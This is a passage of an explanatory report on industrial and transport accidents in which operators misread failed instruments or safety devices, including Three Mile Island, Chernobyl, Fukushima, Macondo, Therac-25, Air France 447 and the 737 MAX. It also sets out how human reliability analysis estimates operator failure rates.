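The operators at Browns Ferry had lights that showed whether valves had opened, whereas a light at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed only what the control system had signaled a valve to do.

Early on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The reactor scrammed as designed. The valve should have closed again within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out because the system had stopped sending the valve a signal to open, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

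A presidential commission led by John Kemeny reported later that year on what followed. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and concluded that the system had too much water. Their training had stressed not letting this tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, when the reactor was in fact losing water.

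The operators did have evidence that the valve was open. The pipe beyond it was at about 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But they knew that a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and that the pipe usually ran hot, so they explained the reading away. This was fairly reasonable. They had learned to ignore high readings because the plant had kept running with a small fault that produced the same symptom as a dangerous one.

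The leak continued for about two hours and twenty minutes before someone closed a second valve and stopped it. By then part of the core had lost its water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

The commission also described a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open, and operators also cut back the emergency pumps because the water level was misleading. The reactor was at low power, and the crew found and stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, without serious damage. Engineers at the manufacturer then asked for clearer instructions to be sent to other plants, but these did not go out before Three Mile Island. As at Salem, the organisation did not act on a harmless warning. Both crews made the same early mistake, which probably had more to do with their shared training and instruments than with individual failings.

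### Chernobyl, 1986

At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, the emergency shutdown system briefly increased the reaction it was meant to stop. On 26 April 1986, operators were running a low-power test with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. At 1:23 a.m., someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the rods moved down, graphite sections at their lower ends displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons, which increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. Power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within about ten seconds.

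Pressing the button was the correct planned action. But the shutdown system made things worse, and the crew had no time to do anything else after pressing the button, so discipline could not have saved them.

Afterwards, according to survivors' accounts, senior staff thought that a tank had exploded and that the reactor was intact. They sent two trainees to lower the rods by hand and had others pump water towards the destroyed core. Several people who carried out these orders died of radiation sickness. The radiation meters went off the scale, which could be put down to faulty meters, but so much graphite lay on the ground outside that it could have come only from the core. Plant managers were still reporting an intact reactor hours later. Staff explained away the signs that the core was destroyed while improvising ways to shut it down and cool it.

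This disbelief is understandable, because the staff had learned that this type of reactor could not explode, and a belief like that is very hard to give up. Most of their readings could also fit a smaller accident. The graphite was much harder to explain, but those who saw it had to convince managers who had not seen it.

The official judgement of the Chernobyl operators changed as investigators learned more about the reactor. In 1986, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency relied on the Soviet account and put most of the blame on operators who had broken rules. In 1992, the same group issued a revised report that gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Soviet specialists had noticed the effect of the rods at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made it clear to the operators at Chernobyl.

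### Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2011

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had an isolation condenser, an emergency system that cools reactor steam in a tank of water and returns it to the reactor without a pump. It started automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The operators then switched it on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, as their procedures required. Less than an hour after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off almost all electricity, including the power for the control-room instruments.

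The loss of power also caused valves in the condenser system to close. The operators could not tell, because the indicator lights had gone dark. An investigation committee appointed by the Japanese government later found that none of the operators on shift had ever used the condenser in actual operation before that day. They knew that it should release a great deal of steam outside the building, but had never seen this happen. People who went to look saw a little steam, which others took as a sign that the system was working.

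At about 6:20 in the evening, some indicator lights came back on and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them, saw steam briefly, and soon closed one again because they feared that the tank had run dry. Staff at the plant's emergency centre, in a separate building, did not learn of this and went on assuming that the condenser was cooling the reactor. Later that evening a water gauge started working again and wrongly showed water above the top of the fuel, which agreed with what they already believed.

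The managers changed their minds shortly before midnight, about eight hours after the tsunami, when a reading showed very high pressure in the containment vessel. The fuel had probably begun to melt hours earlier. The operators in the control room had suspected trouble much sooner than the managers and had improvised sensibly. For most of the evening, the emergency centre had very little contrary evidence to dismiss, so its mistake was closer to missing a failure than to explaining one away.

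It's unclear how much a correct diagnosis would have helped. The plant had few other ways to get water into the reactor, and the roads and buildings were full of debris. But managers who thought Unit 1 had cooling had less reason to hurry, and for some of that evening they worried more about Unit 2.

### Acting without knowing what had failed

These cases involve two delays, the time people took to make the plant safe and the time they took to learn which device had failed.

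| Event | Time to the key safe action | Time until staff knew what had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Salem, 22 February | 3.6 seconds | 4 days |
| Salem, 25 February | 25 seconds | About 30 minutes |
| Browns Ferry 3 | 14 minutes | At once, though not the cause |
| Three Mile Island | About 2 hours 20 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Chernobyl | None was possible | Hours |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1 | Too late to save the core | About 8 hours |

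At Salem, the operators did not need a correct diagnosis to respond safely. Using the same switch was right whether the breakers had failed or the alarm was false, even if the crew did not know which. At Three Mile Island, the operators had no reason to close the valve behind the open one, or to turn the emergency pumps back up, until they realised that the first valve was open. Because they believed it was closed, they left the second valve open and the pumps turned down.

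The two cases are not entirely comparable, because the Salem crews had working instruments and a reactor at low power, while the Fukushima crews were working by torchlight after a natural disaster. Even so, Salem's revised procedure follows the same logic, since it requires the operator to scram when the system signals for it and to work out afterwards whether the signal was genuine. A manager could likewise tell the depot's operator to press the button when the lamp lights and check the lamp afterwards.

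In both places the rule makes sense because an unnecessary response does little harm compared with the accident it might prevent. But the rule works only if the response is safe, and the operators at Chernobyl had good reason to think theirs was safe when it was not.

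## Cases from drilling, medicine, rail, aviation and spaceflight

The operators at Salem had a switch that was safe to turn whether or not they understood the fault. People who work with oil wells, radiation machines, trains and aircraft often have no such switch, or do not realise they should use it. Four of the six cases here ended in deaths. In the other two, Apollo 13 and a Soviet missile alarm, people coped. All are famous, so they are as open to hindsight and selection bias as the reactor accidents.

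### Macondo, 2010

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, so that another rig could later produce oil from it. Cement at the bottom of the well had to keep oil and gas out. If the cement failed, the crew could close the well with a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew.

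Only a negative pressure test could check the cement. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well, closes the well and waits. If the pressure rises again, something is leaking in. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) reconstructs the test from recorded data. Just before 5 p.m., the crew released pressure from the drill pipe, but the pressure climbed back to 1,262 pounds per square inch (psi). On the second attempt, it reached 773 psi before they released it. After the third, it rose from zero to 1,400 psi, about what they would have seen with no cement in the well.

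The crew attributed the early readings to a leaking rubber seal in the blowout preventer, because fluid was disappearing from the riser, the pipe between the rig and the seabed. They tightened the seal and refilled the riser, which then stayed full. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, a leaking seal was easy to believe in because the well had passed a different pressure test that day and such leaks were not uncommon (CSB, 2016). But a leaking seal could not explain why the pressure rose again after the crew had tightened it.

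Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, then reportedly attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid in the riser pressed on the seal and raised the pressure below, and said this happened all the time. Every expert the commission's investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Anderson died that night. This account comes from three BP employees, who agree with one another, but Transocean disputes it.

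Don Vidrine, one of BP's two managers on the rig, kept questioning the reading for so long that the drilling crew found it funny. He had them repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe into the same well. Its pressure stayed at zero for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. Two pipes open to the same well should show the same pressure, so the difference meant something was wrong. Thick fluid that the crew had pumped in earlier may have blocked the kill line. Vidrine was right to look for separate evidence, but everyone then accepted the reassuring zero without explaining the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe.

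No written procedure specified what pressure would count as a failure or what to do if the test failed. Nobody seems to have asked BP's engineers on shore for help. Vidrine mentioned the trouble to one of them by telephone shortly before 9 p.m., but said the crew had resolved it.

By then the crew was replacing the heavy drilling fluid in the riser with seawater, and oil and gas had begun to enter the well. From 9:01 the drill-pipe pressure rose when it should have been falling, and nobody noticed. At 9:30 the crew saw an odd difference between two pressures and stopped the pumps to investigate, but did not close the well. Drilling fluid burst onto the rig floor between 9:40 and 9:43. Anderson activated the blowout preventer at about 9:41. The first explosion came at 9:49, and eleven people died.

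According to the National Commission, the crew would have prevented the blowout by closing the well first and investigating afterwards. Salem adopted the same rule after its breakers failed. Once fluid reached the rig, the crew had six to nine minutes at most. They also sent the gas through equipment that released it over the rig, instead of piping it overboard. Transocean's procedure for gas in the riser recommended the overboard pipe only in its ninth step.

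### Why the blowout preventer did not seal the well

BP and Transocean both required two barriers against a blowout. They counted an open blowout preventer as one of them because the crew or an emergency system could close it. The crew could close it in time only if they recognised the danger, so the false belief about the cement weakened both barriers.

The automatic backup also had faults. If an explosion cut the connection to the rig, either of two control units on the seabed could trigger blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. CSB's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) found that a wiring fault had drained one unit's battery. The other unit had a valve with two coils wired to work against each other. By luck, a second flat battery had probably disabled one of the coils, so the valve opened and the blades moved.

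The blowout preventer at Macondo did not seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre. Other investigators had assumed that the pipe bent days later, but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that it probably buckled in the first minutes, after the crew's attempt to close the well created a large pressure difference across the pipe wall. If so, the crew took the correct action too late, and it contributed to the failure of the last defence. The well leaked for 87 days, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill*.

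Every week, BP and Transocean tested the parts of the blowout preventer used in daily drilling. Those tests could not reveal the faults in its emergency system, which neither regulations nor industry guidance required anyone to test.

### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Earlier models had physical devices that blocked a dangerous beam, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced many of these with software.

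The machine made retrying easy. After a fault that the software classed as minor, it paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed with the same settings. *The Operator Interface* explains that this worked up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64.

In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused a few seconds into a treatment and indicated that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and kept doing so after each pause until the machine shut down at the fifth. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected a switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at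 least 100,000 times safer.

A hospital in Yakima, Washington, received this modification in September. That December, a patient there developed a striped red burn after treatment, and the staff kept treating her with the same machine. AECL told the hospital that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after investigators understood later accidents.

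In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw the error message "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed "P" to continue the treatment, and the machine gave him a second overdose. The camera in the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear him. AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault and said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital then put the machine back into use.

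Three weeks later, the same operator saw the same message. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, which gave her evidence that did not depend on the software. She went to him at once, and the hospital's physicist took the machine out of service. She and the physicist then worked out how to reproduce the fault, which occurred when an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly.

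The operators' behaviour is easy to understand. Staff at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose faults on some days, and nearly all were harmless. The Tyler operator had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. AECL's engineers had less excuse, because they had weeks to investigate and reports from several hospitals. They treated their failure to reproduce the fault as evidence that it did not exist. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation ever took place, so the record of AECL's internal work is incomplete.

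### Washington Metro, 2009

The Washington Metro detected trains with electrical circuits in the track. Each circuit sent a signal along a stretch of rail, and a train's wheels cut it off, so the system treated a missing signal as a train. Most faults were safe because they also cut off the signal, as a broken wire would, and made the track appear occupied. But near Fort Totten station, a stray electrical oscillation reached one receiver and imitated the signal, so the system treated the track as empty even when a train was on it.

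After workers replaced a component on 17 June 2009, the track circuit missed nearly every train for five days. Nobody was hurt at first, because the trains kept moving and the next circuit detected them. On 22 June, a train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty stretch. The train behind was under automatic control and received a command to keep going at up to 55 mph. Its operator applied the emergency brake when she saw the stationary train, but the trains collided seconds later, killing her and eight passengers.

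Controllers and maintenance staff had a much better chance to prevent the collision than she did. Their computer raised an alarm when a track circuit behaved inconsistently, but it raised thousands in an ordinary week, and federal investigators found that staff had stopped treating them as warnings. The air traffic controllers Wickens studied coped with many false alerts because they could follow the aircraft on radar. The Metro's controllers could not check alarms this way because their display of train positions relied on the same track circuits as the alarms.

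The Metro had also had a warning in 2005, when track circuits near Rosslyn station failed to detect trains and train operators saw the danger and stopped in time. Engineers then developed a better test for such faults, but the technicians at Fort Totten in 2009 did not use it. As at Three Mile Island, a harmless failure elsewhere had revealed the problem, but the organisation did not make sure that the people who needed to know about it were told.

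### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The times in the table come from the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

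| Time after autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying begins to raise the nose; the stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot adds power and raises the nose |
| About 1 minute | All three airspeed displays agree |
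| 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops, just after the captain returns |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power at their usual cruising settings, the aircraft would probably have flown safely until the ice cleared. Both had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but not at high altitude, so like Casner's pilots they faced a known emergency in a form they had not practised.

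The crew never mentioned the stall warning in their recorded conversation, according to KANW's *Report blames sensor, pilot error in Air France crash* (2011). They may not have taken it in, like the students who looked at a gauge without noticing what it showed, or they may have distrusted it because it first sounded just as the airspeed readings failed. The recording does not show which. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that the chief investigator thought the co-pilots never understood they were in a stall.

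The stall warning came from separate sensors that measured the angle of the airflow, so at first it was good independent evidence. But the system ignored those sensors when the measured airspeed was very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. A pilot using the warning to judge what helped would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose made things worse.

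BEA also reviewed 13 earlier flights in which similar Airbus aircraft temporarily lost reliable airspeed. All of those crews kept control, so the accident does not show that most crews would have crashed. The stall warning sounded on most of the 13 flights, and few crews carried out the full procedure. Many survived by changing little and waiting.

### Apollo 13, 1970

Apollo 13 was nearly 56 hours into its flight to the Moon when the astronauts heard a loud bang. An oxygen tank had failed, and two of the three fuel cells that made the spacecraft's electricity soon stopped working.

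Like many of the operators in the other cases, the controllers in Houston suspected the instruments. According to NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board*, they spent the first three or four minutes checking whether the readings were genuine. They had good reasons to doubt them. The tank's quantity gauge had failed nine hours earlier, the data had just cut out for 1.8 seconds, and some readings were above 100% or below zero. The fuel cells had also failed faster than anyone could explain.

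However, the controllers used their doubt to decide what to check next. They asked the crew to read out their gauges, and restored power to the circuit that measured the damaged tank. About 14 minutes after the bang, the commander, Jim Lovell, looked out of the window and saw gas escaping into space, which was evidence that did not depend on any gauge. When the damaged tank read empty and the other was losing pressure, the controllers understood how serious the situation was.

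They also protected the crew before they understood the fault. The astronauts connected a battery to support the remaining fuel cell, and Houston directed them through a written checklist to cut power use. They also tried to reconnect the dead fuel cells and restore the oxygen pressure. Just over an hour after the accident, they closed the valves to one of the dead cells to see whether this would stop the leak, although nobody could restart the cell in flight afterwards.

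The lunar module, the craft built to land on the Moon, had its own oxygen and batteries. The crew began powering it up 57 hours 40 minutes into the flight, and the last fuel cell in the main craft stopped supplying current about 35 minutes later. They shut down the main craft 2 hours 45 minutes after the accident to save its batteries for the return to Earth.

Engineers and controllers had already considered using the lunar module as a lifeboat. In a simulation before Apollo 10 in 1969, trainers disabled the fuel cells at a similar point in the flight, and the controllers could not get the lunar module ready in time. Some considered the scenario unrealistic, but a few engineers kept working on procedures for it. Apollo 9 had also tested the lunar module's engine while the two craft were docked. The controllers still had to adapt these plans, and engineers had to improvise a way to remove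 carbon dioxide with filters from the main craft. They tested the device on the ground before the astronauts built one.

NASA concluded that nobody could have repaired the failure, however quickly they diagnosed it. The initial disbelief therefore cost little.

### The Soviet missile alarm, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was genuine. He reported that it was false. Ground radar later confirmed that no missiles were coming. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the satellites' sensors.

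Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not detected anything, though it could not yet have detected missiles in flight. He also said he had not been certain and had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

His reasoning resembles the calculation for the depot's lamp, since a surprise attack was very unlikely on any given night. Five reported launches were little stronger evidence than one, because the reports all came from one system, like several lamps on the same power supply.

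The case is weak evidence that people judge such alarms well. Most of the details come from interviews Petrov gave years later, and he might have reasoned the same way about a real attack that began with a few missiles. It is also unclear whether war would have followed if he had confirmed the alarm, because his superiors could have waited for the radar.

### What separated recovery from loss

| Event | Time to act | Separate evidence | Safe action |
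|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo | Nearly five hours after the first failed test | A second pipe, probably blocked | Close the well |
| Therac-25, Tyler, March 1986 | Seconds before the second dose | None, with the camera and intercom out | Stop and check the patient |
| Washington Metro | Five days for staff, seconds for the train operator | None in the control room | Stop trains using the faulty track |
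| Air France 447 | About four minutes, less to recover | Stall warning and falling altitude | Hold steady, then lower the nose once stalled |
| Apollo 13 | About two hours | Gas seen through the window | Save power and move to the lunar module |
| Soviet alarm | A few minutes | Ground radar, but only later | Avoid confirming an attack |

More time did not always lead to a better result. The Macondo crew had longer than Apollo 13's controllers but spent much of it defending the belief that the cement was sound. Separate evidence helped the Tyler operator in April and the Apollo controllers because they changed their minds in response to it. At Macondo, a second reading made matters worse because people used it to dismiss the first.

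In most of the failures, the operators could have taken a simple, safe action but did not see that they needed to. Closing the Macondo well or stopping a radiation treatment would have caused some delay and expense. Petrov's case was different because the drastic response was dangerous. An instruction to act on every alarm and investigate later would have saved the Deepwater Horizon, but it would have been reckless in Petrov's bunker.

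Formal authority to stop was not enough either. The rig's crew could halt work over a safety concern, and BP's managers had the final say on the test, but the National Commission thinks a wish for consensus probably blurred who was responsible. On Air France 447, the co-pilot who was not flying said "controls to the left" and took over, but the other took control back almost immediately without saying so. By contrast, Apollo 13's flight director had clear authority over the controllers, and Petrov knew he was responsible for making the report.

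These cases also differ in luck. Apollo 13's tank failed on the way to the Moon, while the lunar module was still full of supplies. If it had failed on the way home, after the astronauts had used and discarded the module, the controllers could have done everything right and still lost the crew.

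## What safety analyses assume operators will do

Engineers have to judge whether a plant is safe before anything has gone wrong, without knowing whether its operators will behave like Apollo 13's controllers or like the crew at Macondo. So they give the operator a failure rate, much as they would a valve. This rate, called a human error probability, is an analyst's estimate of the chance that an operator fails at a given task. Producing these estimates is called human reliability analysis.

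### From a task to a number

In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC, Kelly and Boring (2009) describe how an analyst lists the ways operators could go wrong, places each one in a model of the accident, and gives it a probability. Ordinary performance means between one failure in 100 and one in 1,000, and poor performance means anything from one in ten to certain failure. Analysts often begin with a deliberately high probability of failure, such as 0.5, and study the task closely only if that figure makes a difference to the plant's total risk. Kelly and Boring warn that regulation tempts people to make the estimates unrealistically low.

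The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst works out how long a control-room crew has to diagnose a problem, then uses a curve to estimate how likely they are to do it in that time. The handbook's standard values follow.

| Time available for diagnosis | Chance that the crew fails to diagnose the problem |
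|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

The analyst then adds the chance of a slip in carrying out the action, and adjusts for factors such as stress. The curve doesn't account for whether the operators believe their instruments. At Three Mile Island, the operators didn't recognise that the valve was open for about 2 hours and 20 minutes. On the curve, the chance of failure after that long is below 1 in 10,000. One accident can't disprove a probability that small, but the crew at Davis-Besse had earlier made the same mistake for about 20 minutes.

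Another method, HCR/ORE, uses response times from simulators where it can. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, explain that it assumes the logarithms of crews' response times follow a bell curve. The chance that a crew has not responded by time t is then

P(no response by t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T½)/σ)

where T½ is the time by which half of all crews have responded, σ measures how much crews differ, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Suppose that half of the depot's operators press the button within two minutes, that σ is 0.7, and that the tank overflows after ten minutes. About 1% of operators will be too late. If doubts about the lamp double the typical response time to four minutes, nearly 10% will be. Analysts do lengthen T½ for difficult conditions, by 44% in a serious emergency for example,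 but the standard adjustments cover only experience, stress and the quality of the controls. Kancev and Hausherr also point out that the method in effect assumes a crew will always reach the right diagnosis if it has enough time.

In the British Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), the analyst first matches the task to the closest of a few general descriptions, each with its own failure rate. A routine, highly practised task done quickly has a rate of 0.02. A totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences, has a rate of 0.55. If the situation is important and is new or rarely occurs, the analyst can multiply the rate by up to 17, which would raise the routine task's 0.02 to as much as 0.34. With either approach, the analyst could give someone on an unrehearsed branch a failure rate of roughly a third to a half.

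Process plants such as the depot use a simpler rule. Under the international standard IEC 61511, a company can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system. Alarms usually come through that system, so analysts normally assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to at least one alarm in ten, however good the operator is.

### Comparing the estimates with real crews

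The evidence behind these numbers is thin. According to Kancev and Hausherr, THERP's data consist of expert judgement and a few measurements, mostly from the 1960s and from outside the nuclear industry. Jensen Hughes, an engineering consultancy that defends much of the method, describes THERP's time curve in its slides as "wildly speculative" and notes that this is acknowledged in the handbook. The simulator data behind HCR/ORE are not public, so outsiders cannot check them.

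Some of the estimates have nevertheless held up fairly well. In *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (1995), Gore, Dukelow and colleagues collected 4,071 critical tasks from the simulator examinations of American nuclear operators, who failed only 45 of them. A shortened version of THERP overestimated the failure rate about twofold on average, with estimates that were roughly right for the easiest tasks and too high for harder ones. But the researchers tested only the part of the method that covers carrying out an action after a correct diagnosis. The operators also knew they were being examined, and Gore and colleagues draw no conclusion about real accidents.

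The methods are worse at predicting diagnosis. For NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 licensed crews would perform in a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway, without seeing the results. Every crew identified and isolated a leaking steam generator in a standard scenario, but 7 of the 14 failed when the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. Several teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, often because they paid little attention to diagnosis. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator can't ensure a cautious analysis just by choosing a method that is supposed to be pessimistic.

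The choice of method can also change the estimates a great deal. Kancev and Hausherr applied both THERP and HCR/ORE to the diagnosis of 25 operator actions at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland. Switching from THERP to HCR/ORE raised the estimated failure rate for one action from 0.45% to 5.3% and cut it for others to about a quarter of the THERP value. The switch also lowered the plant's estimated frequency of core damage by about a third.

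### Why the operator's usual record is the wrong figure

Suppose the depot's analyst accepts the figure of one in ten for the operator. The safety device fails once in 10,000 demands, so the chance of an overflow on each demand is

P(device fails) × P(operator fails, given that the device has failed) = 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If surprise makes the operator fail half the time, the chance becomes one in 20,000, which is five times higher.

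The calculation requires the operator's failure rate when the device has failed, and an operator's general record is almost no guide to that rate. Only about one in a hundred of the depot's lamp alarms is real, so an operator who handled every false alarm correctly and mishandled every real one would have a success rate of about 99% and prevent no overflows.

That is an extreme case, because at first the operator can't tell a real light from a false one. But real failures tend to come with other problems that make the operator's job harder. A power cut can disable both the device and the lamp, as happened to the condenser and its indicators at Fukushima after the tsunami. Trust in the device also matters. Skitka's students missed far more events when they had an aid to rely on.

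This is a good argument for the process standard's limit. Even if operators failed every time, an analyst who assumed one failure in ten would have understated the risk by only a factor of ten, while one who assumed one in 1,000 would have understated it by a factor of 1,000.

THERP can adjust for linked failures, though its method is meant for cases where one human error follows another. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, and a formula raises the probability p of the second error. The table applies those formulas to the depot, with p = 0.1.

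| Dependence between device and operator | Formula | Operator fails | Overflows per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 23% | 23 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Choosing the level takes judgement, and analysts can be too pessimistic. In another of the Halden scenarios, some crews failed to start an emergency cooling method before the steam generators boiled dry, but all of them started it later, in time to save the core. Most of the analysts had used THERP's formulas and expected more crews to fail the second time. The NRC report suggests that analysts consider what new information reaches the crew after the first error, as well as whether the same people are in the same room.

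### The Salem calculation

The NRC later estimated how close the two failed scrams at Salem had come to damaging the reactor core. In NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the automatic scram would normally fail 2.8 times in 10,000 demands. The analysts changed this to 1, because it had failed. They left the chance that the operators would not scram the reactor by hand at its default value of 0.1. If both scrams failed, the core could be damaged because the pressure rose too far, because the backup feedwater supply failed, or because nobody managed to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. Together these had a probability of about 0.023, so the chance of core damage in each event was

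1 × 0.1 × 0.023 = 0.0023

or 2.3 in 1,000. The total for the two events was 4.6 in 1,000.

Every route to core damage in this calculation includes the 0.1 probability that the operators fail. If the true probability were 0.5, the result for each event would be about 1 in 87. The two events don't show which figure is closer to the truth. The operators succeeded both times, but on 22 February they turned the switch without knowing that the automatic scram had failed, so only the second event tested their response to its alarm. Operators who failed half the time would have an even chance of passing one such test.

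NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*, an analysis of the earlier breaker failures at Salem's other reactor, treats the equipment much more carefully. It assumes that one breaker fails 1.5 times in 1,000 demands. If the two breakers failed independently, both would fail about twice in a million demands. The analysis instead assumes that once one breaker has failed, the other fails 19% of the time, which puts the chance of a failed automatic scram at 2.8 in 10,000. For January 1983, when a single breaker stuck, it raises that chance to 19%.

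The analysts left the 0.1 probability of operator failure unchanged, reasoning that the stuck breaker had not affected the manual scram. That figure applies only when the automatic scram has failed, so it is already meant to account for that condition. But it was a default value, not one based on measurements of Salem's operators in that situation.

The Salem result also implicitly depends on a second human estimate, which is how much one crew error raises the chance of another. The largest contribution comes from cases where the crew fails to scram the reactor and then fails to inject boron, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01. The analysis multiplies these, treating the errors as independent. If THERP's high level of dependence applied, the chance of core damage would be about 5% instead of 0.23%. The Halden results suggest that this may be too pessimistic, since a crew that has missed one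 chance often gets new evidence before the next. Still, an analyst could change the result twentyfold by changing only this assumption about the crew.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers also make assumptions about people, sometimes unquantified ones. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS. It moved the tail surfaces to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. One faulty sensor could activate MCAS, and the pilots would then have to stop it.

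*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, lists four assumptions Boeing made about those pilots. They would easily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way. Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength. They would act at once to remove the extra force on the controls, and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

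Partly because of these optimistic assumptions about pilots, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A hazard's rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so the assumptions also lowered the standard that the equipment had to meet.

Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator, but it moved the tail surfaces directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. A real sensor fault also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to handle several problems at once, rather than the one fairly clear problem that pilots faced in the simulator.

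Three crews experienced the real fault. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several nose-down movements and then switched off the electric trim, which MCAS needed. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again, left it off and landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes before losing control, and 189 people died.

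The FAA then told pilots to switch off the trim and leave it off. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched it off, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest they switched it back on about half a minute before the crash, which killed 157 people.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed. Three flights are too few to give a failure rate, and the first might have attracted little attention if the same aircraft had not crashed on its next flight. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could cause, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA and industry had noted the lack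 of such methods in a joint 2002 study.

### Adding devices or training people

After Salem, the NRC mainly tried to make reactors depend less on the operator's response. Each breaker there had two mechanisms for opening it. The automatic signal used only one, which had jammed, but the manual scram worked because the switch used both. According to NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency required owners of Westinghouse and similar reactors to connect the automatic signal to the second mechanism too. They also had to test the two mechanisms separately, improve maintenance, and, before restarting a reactor, find out why it had shut down.

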